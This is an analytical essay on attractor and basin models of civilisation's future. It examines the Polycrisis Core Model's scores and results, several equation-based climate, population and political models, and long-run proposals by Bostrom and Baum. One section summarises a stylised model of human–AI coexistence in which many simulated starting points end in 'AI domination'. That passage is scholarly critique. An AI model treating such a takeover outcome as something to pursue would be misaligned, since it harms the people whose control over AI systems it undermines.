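The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, built the Polycrisis Core Model to study how global crises feed one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 descriptors of the world: type of polity, world order, conflict, information technology, economy, inequality, health, food, energy, transport and climate. An earlier outline, the institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, had ten.

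Five of the descriptors have five states, two have four and four have three, which makes 45 states and 5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000 scenarios. The matrix has 1,832 scores, one for every pair of states from different descriptors. Because the scores in each group must sum to zero, the team could choose only 1,382 of them freely. Each score is the team's judgement about effects in 2040, based on data, published studies and expert knowledge.

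The team has presented three sets of results. The latest are in Homer-Dixon's *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*, a second set of slides.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession rule | global | allowed-local | not given |
| Attractors | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Largest basin | 1,009,056 | 1,674,576 | about 1.8 million |
| Collapse basin | 539,844 | 688,451 | 677,000 |
| Hope basin | 11,118 | 51,733 | about 67,000 |

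The Hope attractor has strong democracies, a rules-based world order, little violence, guided economic growth, low inequality and technological breakthroughs in energy and farming, though the world still warms by 2.5 to 4°C. In the collapse attractor, which the team first named "Mad Max", states, economies and food production have failed. In every version that lists its states, the attractor with the largest basin is a world of illiberal democracies, low growth, high inequality and civil or proxy wars.

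The basin share of Hope rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and then to about 1.7%. The allowed-local rule, which the team used in April 2026, is the local rule restricted to moves the team has listed as possible. For instance, the burden of disease must pass through medium to fall from high to low, and an economy can drop from laissez-faire growth to unmanaged failure in one step but needs two to return. The change of rule could therefore have altered the basins considerably, as it does in the 12-scenario example.

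The scores changed as well. A scenario's total impact score, which is the sum of the totals for its own states, depends only on the matrix. Hope's score rose from 81 in August 2025 to 85 in April 2026, although its 11 states were the same. The energy state of the collapse attractor also changed, which a new succession rule cannot cause. Because both the rule and the scores changed, these figures cannot show why the Hope basin grew. The team could find out by running the 2025 matrix under the 2026 rule. A new rule cannot change the number of consistent scenarios either, so the drop from 11 attractors to 10 by August 2026 means that the team had revised the matrix again.

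In the August 2025 version, the 11 basins add up to 3,590,253 scenarios, which leaves 459,747, or 11%, unaccounted for. Weimer-Jehle proves that every succession ends either in a consistent scenario or in a cycle. Unless the software left some scenarios out because of ties, the missing ones must end in cycles. They outnumber the scenarios in the Hope basin by 41 to 1. Homer-Dixon and colleagues do not discuss them and describe every inconsistent scenario as moving to its closest consistent one. If these cycles are artefacts of the global rule, like the one that Schweizer and colleagues found, the team had a good reason to abandon that rule. Vanessa Schweizer also co-authored the 2025 results.

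The number of attractors is less definite than it looks. For each consistent scenario, the software reports the smallest lead that any descriptor's chosen state has over its best alternative. In August 2025 this lead was 2 points for Hope, 1 for collapse and 0 for the other nine, so each of the nine has at least one descriptor whose chosen state is tied with an alternative. Two pairs of these nine differ only in whether the world warms by 2.5 to 4°C or by more. Another pair differs only in whether the typical country is an illiberal democracy or a strong autocracy, and the remaining three differ only in the type of violence.

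If a disturbance moved the world from one member of such a group to another, the scores would give no reason to expect it to return. By the definition of an attractor, the nine scenarios are therefore better counted as four, or six with Hope and collapse included. Homer-Dixon and colleagues merge all nine into one, "Illiberal Decline", because the scenarios involve similar levels of wellbeing, which leaves three main futures.

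The team treats a high total impact score as a sign that a basin is deep and its attractor hard to leave. Weimer-Jehle proves something close to this for symmetric matrices, in which any two states affect each other equally. Every step of the local rule then raises the total impact score, so cycles cannot occur. In other matrices, a step may not raise the score. In the 12-scenario example, (B, B, A) moves to the attractor (B, A, A), although both have a total impact score of 5.

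The order of succession steps is not a timetable either, because a step has no duration. Climate, which the model represents by warming up to 2100, can change in a single step, just as the economy can. Schweizer and colleagues add that succession makes sense only for descriptors that can return to earlier states, and that a technological breakthrough, for example, may not be reversible. The model's food and energy descriptors both have a breakthrough state. The allowed-local rule has an advantage over the others here, because its list of allowed moves can exclude reversing a breakthrough.

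### A route into the Hope basin

The team has also looked for ways to reach the Hope attractor from the present. It describes today's world as a scenario. According to Homer-Dixon's August slides, this scenario leads to the attractor with the largest basin, now called Deterioration. The team then searches the Hope basin for scenarios close to the present. In the April version, one was two material steps and two social steps away. A step is a move between neighbouring states of a descriptor.

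Homer-Dixon turns this into a two-stage plan. First, people would deliberately bring about one of the scenarios in the Hope basin by 2040. After that, he expects the world's self-reinforcing processes to move it to the basin's attractor.

Four steps is a short distance in this model, because less than 1% of the 4.05 million scenarios (33,888) differ from any given one in four descriptors or fewer. But this count gives every step equal weight, even one as large as the world economy moving from low growth to guided growth. The succession rule also does not explain how people would take these steps, because it leads from the present scenario to Deterioration.

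The target is also within four steps of a scenario in another basin, so it lies near a basin boundary, where mistakes in the scores matter most. The team found the target by searching about 50,000 scenarios for those nearest the present. If errors have put some scenarios in the wrong basin, such a search can easily pick one of them.

### How much do errors in the scores matter?

Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their model a "crude look at the whole", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and admit that their own values influence the scores. They defend the model for its transparency and because they believe the forces shaping the future depend little on the details of particular mechanisms. They also believe that careful construction makes errors in the scores generally unbiased, so the errors tend to cancel out.

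Random errors partly cancel. Each total in the model is the sum of ten scores, one for each of the other descriptors. If every score is typically wrong by 1 point and the errors are independent, a total is typically wrong by √10, or about 3.2 points, rather than 10. But a scenario's consistency depends on the difference between two totals, and the typical error in that difference is at least √20, or about 4.5 points. In August 2025, Hope's weakest state led its closest rival by 2 points, a lead that errors of this size could easily reverse.

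In the 12-scenario example, a small error in the scores can change the outcome. Suppose the effects of 1A on descriptor 3 are 0, −2 and 2 instead of −1, −2 and 3. Only two of the 32 scores change, each by one point, but (A, A, C) is no longer consistent, and all 12 scenarios lead to (B, A, A) under both the local and the global rule.

Errors in a large matrix need not have such drastic effects, because if one scenario stops being consistent, a very similar one may replace it. Hope remained consistent through at least one revision of the scores, with all its states unchanged. This is some evidence that its existence does not depend on a few doubtful scores, but much weaker evidence about the size of its basin, which grew more than fourfold over the same period.

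Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. People tend to expect good things to cause other good things, and a matrix filled in on that assumption almost automatically has a good attractor and a bad one. For instance, if there are 11 descriptors, each with a good and a bad state, and every state's effect is scored +1 on states of the same kind and −1 on states of the other kind, then the all-good and all-bad scenarios are both consistent. Weimer-Jehle proves more generally that if the scores are symmetrical between the two ends of each descriptor's list of states, the mirror image of every consistent scenario is also consistent.

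The real matrix is more complex, but its results resemble this pattern. By the team's wellbeing scores, Hope has the best state in 9 of the 11 descriptors, and the 2025 version of collapse has the worst in 8. Democracy, peace, health and equality may support one another to this extent. But experts who only assumed so would produce much the same matrix, so the Hope attractor can't show whether they do. In his April slides, Homer-Dixon concludes that the Hope attractor "is real", but the calculation shows only that such a world would be stable if the team's judgements are right.

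In its only outside check so far, the team taught Claude, Anthropic's AI, the structure and mathematics of the model and asked it to produce its own matrix with reasons for the scores. After eight hours, Claude returned a matrix in which 40% of the scores were identical to the team's and 86% were within one point. This matrix had six attractors. Five were bad, and one was nearly identical to Hope.

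The more often the team and Claude chose scores near zero, the more of their reported 86% agreement could be due to chance. Two people choosing at random among all seven scores would agree exactly 14% of the time and come within one point 39% of the time. If they chose only among −1, 0 and 1, these figures would rise to 33% and 78%.

The check is also only partly independent. Claude worked within the structure the team had taught it, so the result cannot show whether the descriptors and states are well chosen. Its training data probably included much of the literature the team relied on, and it may share the assumption that good things go together. Still, an attractor much like Hope appeared again even though 60% of Claude's scores differed from the team's. Hope is therefore less likely to be an accident of individual scores, although both matrices could share a bias.

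Transparency is the stronger part of the team's defence. The team's 2025 results include the full matrix, and it plans to publish reasons for every score. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can change it and rerun the model, without the calculus needed for models built from differential equations. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model*, the project's website, lists an open model that other groups can modify as one of the project's aims. This openness makes particular errors easier to find and correct.

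### What the scores leave out

Even if the team corrected every score, there would still be problems with what the scores mean. In Weimer-Jehle's account, a larger score means a stronger influence, but the Polycrisis team uses it to mean greater confidence that an influence exists. A slight but certain effect can therefore score 3, while an effect that might be enormous but is very uncertain scores 0. The method then adds these scores as if they measured the strength of each influence. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* criticises the wider research programme behind the model for underestimating deep uncertainty, and the same objection applies to a matrix that records great uncertainty as zero influence.

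Adding scores also rules out some ways influences can combine. Suppose that peace holds if two rival states are both armed or both disarmed, but breaks down if only one is armed. Let a₁ and a₀ be the first state's contribution to peace when it is armed and disarmed, and b₁ and b₀ the second's. Peace when both are armed or both are disarmed requires a₁ + b₁ > 0 and a₀ + b₀ > 0, so the four numbers must sum to more than zero. War when only one is armed requires a₁ + b₀ < 0 and a₀ + b₁ < 0, so the same four numbers must also sum to less than zero, which is impossible.

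No scores can meet both requirements. Weimer-Jehle shows that the method can represent any system with a finite number of states if the analyst adds enough auxiliary descriptors, such as a "balance of arms" in this case. But the analyst must know about the interaction to add the right descriptor, and every addition multiplies the number of scenarios.

### Probabilities instead of scores

Cross-impact methods originally used probabilities. In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed a game for an American aluminium company in which each card listed a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how the probabilities of other events changed.

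Roponen and Salo (2023) give this account in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, and see the lack of probabilities in cross-impact balances as a drawback. They accept that the method is easy to use and well suited to exploration, but note that without probabilities a planner cannot combine its results with a risk analysis, or weigh the costs and benefits of a decision by how likely each scenario is. Homer-Dixon and colleagues nevertheless call their attractors the world's most probable futures because they are stable, but the consistency test alone cannot support that claim.

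In Roponen and Salo's method, experts estimate the probability of each state and, for pairs of states a and b, a multiplier

C_ab = P(a given b) / P(a)

If *a* has a probability of 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.5, the probability of *a* is 0.3 when *b* holds. If *b* has a probability of 0.4, both occur with probability 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Experts struggle to give consistent multipliers. In Roponen and Salo's invented example about an island's electricity supply, reasonable-looking estimates produce probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their program therefore searches for scenario probabilities that match the estimates as closely as possible. They applied it to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces.

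This method also has gaps. A multiplier is the same in both directions, so a matrix the size of the Polycrisis Core Model's would need 916 of them. Those multipliers, even combined with a probability for each of the 45 states, would not determine the probabilities of 4.05 million scenarios. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that many sets of probabilities can fit the same estimates. Their program starts from an even spread of probabilities and tends to stay near it where the experts have given no information. The order in which it processes the factors also influences the result.

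A deeper difference between the two methods is that Roponen and Salo's has no attractors or basins. It can estimate how likely a combination of states is, but nothing in the calculation moves from one scenario to the next. Because C_ab equals C_ba, a multiplier also cannot show which of two states causes the other.

Schweizer and colleagues make succession probabilistic, so a step that the scores strongly favour is likely, but a step against them remains possible. The world can then leave any attractor, even the poverty trap. To calculate the chances, the analyst needs a formula that turns differences between scores into probabilities, and the results depend heavily on the choice of formula. With one formula, every other scenario has less than 0.2% of the long-run weight of the favourable outcome with high income and education, while with another the limit is 25%. Schweizer and colleagues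 therefore advise readers to conclude from such results that a scenario appears stable, and to ignore any precise probability attached to it.

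## What do equation-based models of civilisation find?

Each term in a differential equation is a rate, in tonnes, dollars or people per year, so the equation includes amounts and timing, which cross-impact scores lack. An analyst can compare some of these rates with measurements and trace an attractor back to the terms that produce it. In a model with three variables, the tracing takes only a few lines of algebra.

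### Carbon, output and knowledge

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, describe the world by three quantities. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above its pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes (GtC). Y is the world's yearly economic output in dollars. S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy, which they measure by how much renewable energy people have produced so far, in gigajoules (GJ). With time in years, the equations are

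dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

Emissions, E, add carbon to the air, while oceans, plants and soils absorb 2% of the excess, A, each year. Output grows at a basic rate, β, of 3% a year, minus climate damage in proportion to A. Producing renewable energy, R, adds to a stock of knowledge, 2% of which is lost each year.

E and R depend on the three variables. Energy demand, U, is proportional to output, at one gigajoule for every $147. Fossil fuels supply the fraction

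Γ = 1 / (1 + (S/σ)^ρ)

and renewables supply the rest, so R = (1 − Γ)U. Here σ is the amount of knowledge at which the two kinds of energy cost the same, 4 × 10¹² GJ, and ρ is 2. With no knowledge, all energy is fossil. When S equals σ, half of it is. Burning 4.7 × 10¹⁰ GJ of fossil fuel emits 1 GtC.

The model has two attractors. At the "black" one, output is constant, which requires β = θA. Kittel and colleagues set θ at 8.57 × 10⁻⁵, so A is 350 GtC. Natural uptake then removes 350/50 = 7 GtC a year, and emissions must equal this. S is zero, so the economy runs entirely on fossil fuel, and with these emissions it produces about $48 trillion a year, compared with world output of about $70 trillion in 2015. Near this attractor, carbon and output spiral inwards, completing one turn about every 280 years.

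At the "green" attractor, fossil fuel use and excess carbon fall to zero while output and knowledge grow for ever. Kittel and colleagues represent this endless growth as a finite endpoint by replacing each quantity q with q/(q₀ + q), where q₀ is its present value. This maps the present value to 1/2 and infinity to 1.

Halving β to 1.5% moves the black attractor to 0.015/θ = 175 GtC of carbon, emissions of 3.5 GtC a year and output of about $24 trillion. Growth eventually falls to zero with either value of β, but output stops growing at a lower level when β is lower. Kittel and colleagues count a state as desirable if A is below 345 GtC and output is above $40 trillion, roughly its level in 2000. The original black attractor has too much carbon to qualify, and the low-growth one has too little output. With β at 2.7%, the attractor is at 315 GtC and $43.5 trillion, which meets both conditions.

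A subsidy or tax that halves the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels instead lowers σ to 2.83 × 10¹² GJ, which leaves both attractors where they are but enlarges the green one's basin. In the paper's estimate of the present, A is 240 GtC, Y is $70 trillion and S is 5 × 10¹¹ GJ. From there, without the policy, the world gains about 7 billion GJ of knowledge a year and loses 10 billion, and it ends at the black attractor. With the policy, it gains about 14 billion a year, and knowledge accumulates.

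That estimate of S is rough. Kittel and colleagues started from total past production of 2 × 10¹² GJ, halved it to allow for forgetting, and halved it again to be cautious. Without the second halving, the model goes from the present state to the green attractor with no policy.

Some parameter values are better supported than others, and the least certain ones determine where the basin boundary lies. Kittel and colleagues took the basic growth rate and the speed of carbon uptake from an earlier climate-economy model, and the energy figures from published statistics. They chose θ so that growth stops when warming reaches 2°C. At today's carbon level, this choice gives growth of just under 1% a year, whereas the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s. They found no reliable source for the rate at which knowledge fades, so they based it on the length of a working life. They set σ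 at twice past renewable production, which they describe as a very coarse estimate.

### Which assumption decides the outcome?

In *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations in a simple World-Earth model* (2017), Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz model the same planet over thousands of years, leaving out renewable energy. Their five variables are land carbon (in plants and soils), atmospheric carbon, fossil carbon, population and physical capital. Even without people, the carbon equations have two attractors, a forested planet and a desert. In the full model, people harvest biomass, burn fossil fuels and have more or fewer children depending on their well-being.

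Nitzbon and colleagues ran a pre-industrial version of the model, with biomass as the only energy source, and an industrial version with fossil fuels. The long-run outcome depends on a few parameters that describe how productively people use each source.

| Version | Setting | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | best estimate of output per tonne of biomass | population peaks near 1 billion, then dies out on a desert planet |
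| Pre-industrial | half that output | steady population of about 200 million |
| Pre-industrial | 1% of that output, well-being mostly from nature | cycles lasting about 2,000 years |
| Industrial | fossil fuels only | slow extinction on a forested planet |
| Industrial | biomass productivity 5% of fossil | steady population of about 10 billion |
| Industrial | biomass productivity 11% of fossil | collapse to a desert |

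Higher productivity is dangerous here because it lets the population grow further before well-being drops. When the population starts to fall, it is still large enough for its harvest to push the forest into the desert state's basin of attraction. The cycles arise when people's well-being depends directly on the forest. The population then falls soon after the forest shrinks, the forest recovers, and the population grows again. Nitzbon and colleagues find these cycles in only a very small part of the parameter range they explored, and the desert remains an attractor there too.

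In the last two rows of the table, population, capital and output follow nearly the same course for about 800 years. Only temperature and vegetation differ noticeably before the collapse.

Nitzbon and colleagues based the model's carbon parameters on estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, fitted the birth and death formulas to World Bank figures for individual countries, and set fossil productivity to roughly reproduce the extraction of the past 250 years. But they varied the productivity of biomass and the value of nature to well-being because these are hard to estimate, and these two parameters determine the outcome. For the pre-industrial world, the model wrongly predicts extinction at the best estimate, while halving that estimate gives a population close to the medieval one.

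The birth and death formulas also imply that well-being is the same at every resting point with people, which the table doesn't show. If W is well-being in dollars per person per year, the yearly birth rate is 160W/(W² + 2000²) and the death rate is 20/W. These rates are equal only at W = $756, whatever the technology. At every higher level, births exceed deaths, unlike in several rich countries today. Adding renewables to these equations could therefore support more people, but a population of constant size would still be poor. Nitzbon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extensive use of renewables may be the only way to a sustainable and well-developed society.

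A political model with only two variables has three kinds of outcome. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) uses it to study why societies in similar circumstances develop very different states. The variables are the power of the state, controlled by a ruler or an elite, and the power of civil society. Each side can invest to increase its own power. If society starts much stronger, the state ends up weak. If the state starts much stronger, it becomes despotic. If the two start roughly equal, they keep competing and the state becomes "inclusive", with more capacity than a despotic one.

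The assumption behind this is that each side has the strongest incentive to invest when the two are evenly matched. A much simpler pair of equations shows the effect. Let s be the power of the state and c that of society:

ds/dt = i_s − s

dc/dt = i_c − c

Suppose both sides invest 1 as long as the gap between s and c is below 0.5. If the gap is larger, the weaker side invests nothing and the stronger side invests 0.6. A start at s = 0.6, c = 0.4 leads to (1, 1). A start at s = 0.8, c = 0.2 leads to (0.6, 0), a state that dominates society but has less power than the inclusive state at (1, 1). A start at s = 0.2, c = 0.8 leads to (0, 0.6), a strong society with no state. If both sides always invested 1, every start would lead to (1, 1), so the other two attractors exist only because both sides invest less when the gap is large.

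*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) reaches the same three outcomes and illustrates them with Prussia (despotic), Montenegro (weak) and Switzerland (inclusive). These cases make the mechanism more plausible, but three histories cannot locate the boundaries between the basins or show that there are exactly three basins.

### Runs that follow different rules

Uncertain parameters can change the number of attractors, so a single best estimate may mislead. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) ran a larger model 100,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. The model tracks how many people support, oppose or have no view on climate policy, how many adopt climate-friendly behaviour, the effective carbon price, and the resulting emissions and temperature. These parts influence one another. For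 example, people tend towards the opinions common around them, and new technologies get cheaper as more people use them.

Moore and colleagues sorted the runs into five clusters with similar paths of policy and emissions. Average warming in 2100 ranges from 1.8°C in one cluster to 3.6°C in another, relative to 1880–1910. The most common cluster, the "modal path", contains nearly half of the runs, according to *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success*, an article on the climate research website Skeptical Science. The variables that best explain the differences are how people perceive climate change, how cheap and effective the technology for cutting emissions becomes, and how readily political institutions respond to public opinion.

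The 100,000 runs show the effect of uncertainty about the rule of change. To measure a basin, an analyst instead keeps the rule fixed and varies the starting point. Suppose that dx/dt = p − x, and that an analyst draws p evenly between 0 and 1 for each run. In every run, x approaches p from any starting point, so each run has one attractor with a basin share of 100%. The analyst can still sort the final values into five equal bands and find 20% of the runs in each, even though no basin boundary separates the bands.

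The paths in the clusters also end in 2100, when emissions and temperature may still be changing. Moore and colleagues do report possible tipping points in their model, and social conformity could easily produce more than one attractor, because a majority for or against climate policy tends to reinforce itself. To map the basins of attraction, they would have to hold the parameters constant and vary the initial state of opinion and policy.

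Unlike a single run of a small model, their design shows which conclusions survive many choices of parameters. Still, the figure of nearly half depends on the ranges from which they drew those parameters, and historical observations only partly narrowed the ranges. They chose the model's eight feedbacks through a four-day workshop and a literature search, and kept the climate component's parameters fixed.

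The rule also changes from run to run in an April 2026 model of technological civilisation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, 200 times each, to find out how much of that time a civilisation would be active, partly because this affects whether distant observers could detect it.

In each active year, technology rises by a fixed amount and the resource stock falls by a fixed amount, δ. The civilisation collapses when the stock reaches zero, or by chance with a fixed yearly probability. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for r_d years before restarting with a fraction r_f of its original resources, R₀.

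The scenario called Ouroboros has no random hazard, so a short calculation nearly reproduces its result. It starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so the supply lasts 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 280 units, which last 215 years. Another 70 dormant years follow, and the last 30 years are active. That makes 860 of the 1,000 years active, or 86%, compared with an average of 87% in the simulations.

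The attractor is the repeating part, 215 active years followed by 70 dormant ones, in which the civilisation is active only 75% of the time. The large initial stock makes the first thousand years look better than the long run. For Living with the Land, a low-impact rural society, the difference is greater. It is active 38% of the time in the simulations, but in only 24 of every 124 years once the cycle repeats. If there is no random hazard, the long-run active share in any scenario with repeated collapse is

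1 / (1 + r_dδ / (r_fR₀))

Blanco and colleagues conclude that δ and r_f generally matter most. In the formula, however, halving the recovery time r_d has exactly the same effect as halving δ or doubling r_f. Their ranking partly reflects the 1,000-year limit and the ranges they tested, and even within those limits it doesn't hold for every scenario. In Living with the Land, under their rules, shortening recovery from 100 years to 5 raises the active share from 38% to about 87%, while raising r_f from 0.1 to 0.8 raises it only to 70%.

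Some of the other results follow directly from the inputs. Two scenarios, Golden Age and Out of Eden, never collapse because Blanco and colleagues gave them no resource depletion and no hazard. In a third, Transhumanism, resources hardly shrink and the yearly hazard is 1 in 2,000, which implies that 61% of runs avoid collapse. In the simulations, about two-thirds did. The fraction of technology that survives a collapse has a negligible effect on the results because technology does not affect resources or hazards in the equations.

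Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates of technology from an earlier study of the same ten scenarios and derived the other values from the scenarios' narratives. They assigned the values for collapse and recovery by type of government and say that these values are "not based on empirical observation". The simulations give little support to their closing claim that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", because different designs lead to different fates as a result of the values they assigned.

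### Starting points for humans and AI

A second model from April 2026 does map basins. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats humans and AI systems as two groups that can benefit each other, as species do in ecology. The simulated version has four variables: the viability of human life, the level of AI development, the strength of governance and the amount of conflict.

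Chakraborty varied the initial levels of AI development and governance over a 35-by-35 grid, giving 1,225 starting points. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to "low-benefit lock-in", in which neither side gains much. The outcome depended mainly on the initial level of AI development. From low or moderate levels, the system reached coexistence for most initial levels of governance. From high levels, it reached AI domination. A narrow band of starting points between these two regions led to lock-in.

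These shares describe a two-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional state space and depend on the range of the grid. None of the parameters come from data, and Chakraborty presents the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not as measurements of real societies. The paper omits the four equations that produced the grid, so a reader cannot trace the 40.5% to any particular term.

It does print a general model, with one equation for each of many variables. With a single variable, this becomes

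dx/dt = b − ax − νx³

where b is outside support and the last term stops unlimited growth. The coefficient a combines several influences. Self-limitation, governance and the penalty for conflict increase it, and mutual benefit reduces it. If a = −1 and ν = 1, this is the familiar equation dx/dt = x − x³ + h, with b in place of h, and it has two attractors if b is small. If a is positive, it has only one.

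Chakraborty proves the corresponding result for many variables. If the matrix that replaces a is positive definite (the equivalent of a positive number), there is a single resting point and every starting point leads to it. The grid has three basins, so it must come from a case in which this condition fails, or from equations that differ from the general ones. More governance makes the condition easier to meet, which Chakraborty counts as an advantage of governance. But a single attractor may still be a poor outcome, although the paper calls any resting point a "coexistence equilibrium". With b and ν both 1, x settles at 0.68 if a is 1 and at only 0.20 if a is 5. The simulations show a similar effect. An index of coexistence is 0.99 under moderate governance, but falls to 0.32 without governance and to 0.35 with too much.

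The general model also can't produce cycles. Chakraborty defines an overall score for the system and makes the variables always move in the direction that raises it fastest. A system whose score keeps rising can't return to an earlier state, so humans and AI could not alternate in power under these equations, whatever the parameter values.

### Are the attractors discovered or built in?

All of a model's attractors follow from its equations, just as those of the Polycrisis Core Model follow from its scores, so in one sense they are all built in. It is more useful to distinguish outcomes that the modeller put in directly from outcomes that nobody could have predicted from the terms taken separately. Golden Age's survival is of the first kind, while the black attractor of Kittel and colleagues is partly one and partly the other.

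The attractor is at 350 GtC because θ was chosen to make growth stop there, but its existence depends on two feedbacks, climate damage and learning, acting together.

If θ were zero, output would grow by 3% a year without limit. Knowledge fades by at most 2% a year. While it is scarce, each year adds roughly US/σ² of the existing stock, and this fraction would grow by at least 1% a year until additions exceeded losses. Any starting point with some output and some knowledge, however little, would then lead to the green attractor. In the full model, climate damage holds output down, and the smaller economy never produces enough renewable energy for learning to take off. This trap is a real finding about the equations, because neither feedback creates it alone.

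The trap also depends on the exponent ρ being above 1. With ρ = 2, halving a small stock of knowledge halves the losses but cuts the additions to a quarter, so a small stock dwindles to nothing. With ρ = 1, both would halve, so at the black attractor's level of output additions would stay at about 8% of the stock a year and losses at 2%. Any small stock would then grow, and the black state would no longer be an attractor. Kittel and colleagues calculated ρ by dividing a learning exponent of about 0.2, which they based on measured learning rates, by an assumed value of 0.1 for how steeply energy costs rise with production. If that value were 0.2, ρ would be 1 and the trap would disappear.

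Anderies, Barfuss and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience*, ran a similar test on a model of a rich and a poor region that share one atmosphere. Without a climate tipping point, the world economy could always recover once the regions began to cut emissions, although a late start meant deeper losses. They then added a term for extra carbon released once the concentration of carbon dioxide passes 450 parts per million. Recovery then required cuts to begin while the concentration was below about 425 parts per million. Later starts left the world stuck in a poor and damaged condition, a basin created by that one term. They note that a social threshold could have the same effect, for instance if people stopped paying for emission cuts once they became too poor.

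Whether the real world has such a basin therefore depends on whether it has such a threshold, which is a question for climate scientists and social scientists. The model is useful for working out the consequences of a threshold, including the need to act some 25 parts per million before reaching it, but it isn't evidence that the threshold exists, because the threshold is one of its assumptions.

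Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they share terms or authors. Several models have one good and one bad long-run outcome, but three of them (those of Kittel, Nitzbon and Anderies) share a co-author, Jobst Heitzig, and combine economic growth with a carbon cycle. The good outcome also differs between models. Kittel and colleagues get endless growth because cheap renewables remove the only limit in their equations. Nitzbon and colleagues' formulas for births and deaths produce a steady population on $756 a year.

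A modeller can test how much an attractor depends on such choices by replacing each doubtful formula with others that fit the data equally well. An attractor that survives most replacements is more likely to describe the world, though the test covers only the formulas that someone thought to try. The black attractor already fails when a single assumed cost figure doubles. Anderies and colleagues think that the long-run development of societies is open-ended and that attractors for it "might not even exist". A model with a fixed list of variables and a fixed rule cannot test this, whichever formulas it uses.

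## Which attractors have been proposed for the very long run?

Proposals about the next hundred thousand years or more rarely include equations. Most list a few broad outcomes, pick a quantity in which the outcomes differ, and argue that the world will end up in one of them. The choice of quantity largely determines how many outcomes the list contains.

### Futures on a single axis

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, divides possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. His graphs plot a single variable, the level of technological and economic development, against time. A band of levels represents the human condition, with extinction below it and the posthuman condition above it. Development at the posthuman level would change life radically, for instance through an enormous population, very long lifespans or control over what people perceive.

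One axis with two limits leaves little room for a fifth outcome. Civilisation can fall below the lower limit, rise above the upper one or stay between them. If it stays between them, its level either settles (plateau) or keeps rising and falling (recurrent collapse). This would be true under any rule of change, so the number of outcomes follows from the two limits and is not evidence about how civilisations develop. Adding a dividing line at the level of farming societies would split the plateau into a high one and a low one, making five outcomes.

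Bostrom gives arguments about which of the four could last. Recurrent collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and he doubts that such a balance would hold. If each cycle has a 2% chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to the posthuman level, the chance that the pattern survives 100 cycles is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and it approaches zero as the cycles continue. The pattern can go on for ever only if the chance of either outcome shrinks fast enough from cycle to cycle. If that chance starts at 2% and halves with every cycle, the pattern has a 96% chance of never ending.

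A plateau at today's level would mean that humanity has just reached its final condition, during a period of exceptionally rapid change. A somewhat higher plateau would need an obstacle that blocks every route to the posthuman level, whether through biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI. Otherwise, humanity would have to decide to stop short of that level, and the decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom still thinks a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of recurrent collapse, because a very stable political system could maintain it.

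The Technological Completion Conjecture is the closest thing in Bostrom's paper to a force that draws different trajectories together. It holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of discoveries would then affect only when each capability arrives. Bostrom admits that the conjecture could fail, because some capabilities may be unattainable with any amount of effort. The conjecture also doesn't specify how people would use their capabilities, and a democracy and a tyranny with the same technology would be at the same point on his axis.

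Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, also describe four classes, but different ones from Bostrom's. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events do it serious harm. In technological transformation trajectories, technology puts it on a fundamentally different course, and in astronomical trajectories it spreads beyond Earth. Bostrom's extinction and recurrent collapse would both be catastrophe trajectories, while his posthumanity could belong to either of the last two classes.

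The four classes that Baum and colleagues propose describe paths rather than attractors, and paths of different classes can end in the same place. For example, a civilisation that recovers from a catastrophe may reach the same condition as one that never had a catastrophe. The classes also overlap, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, since a technological breakthrough could lead to disaster or to the settlement of space.

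They deliberately leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled, because the right measure of a civilisation depends partly on ethics. If the population doubles while average well-being falls by 40%, total well-being rises by 20%, so the same path goes up on a graph of total well-being and down on a graph of average well-being. Counting animals could make the total negative even today, because people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012 and a substantial fraction of farm animals suffer in factory farms.

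"Status quo" has a similar problem, because it could mean a constant population, a constant growth rate or a constant change in that rate. Over a million years, these lead to entirely different worlds. Baum and colleagues think civilisation is unlikely to stay on any status quo trajectory into the distant future, especially because of slow astronomical changes.

### Values, cooperation and technology

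Tobias Baumann, a researcher who works on risks of future suffering, has proposed a version with an explicit state space. A state s has three parts. The first, p, lists the shares of power that different value systems hold, which add up to 1. The second, c, measures cooperation between them, from 0 (everyone acts from pure self-interest) to 1 (perfect compromise). The third, a, is the level of technology, from 0 (none) to 1 (every physically possible technology). The world changes in steps:

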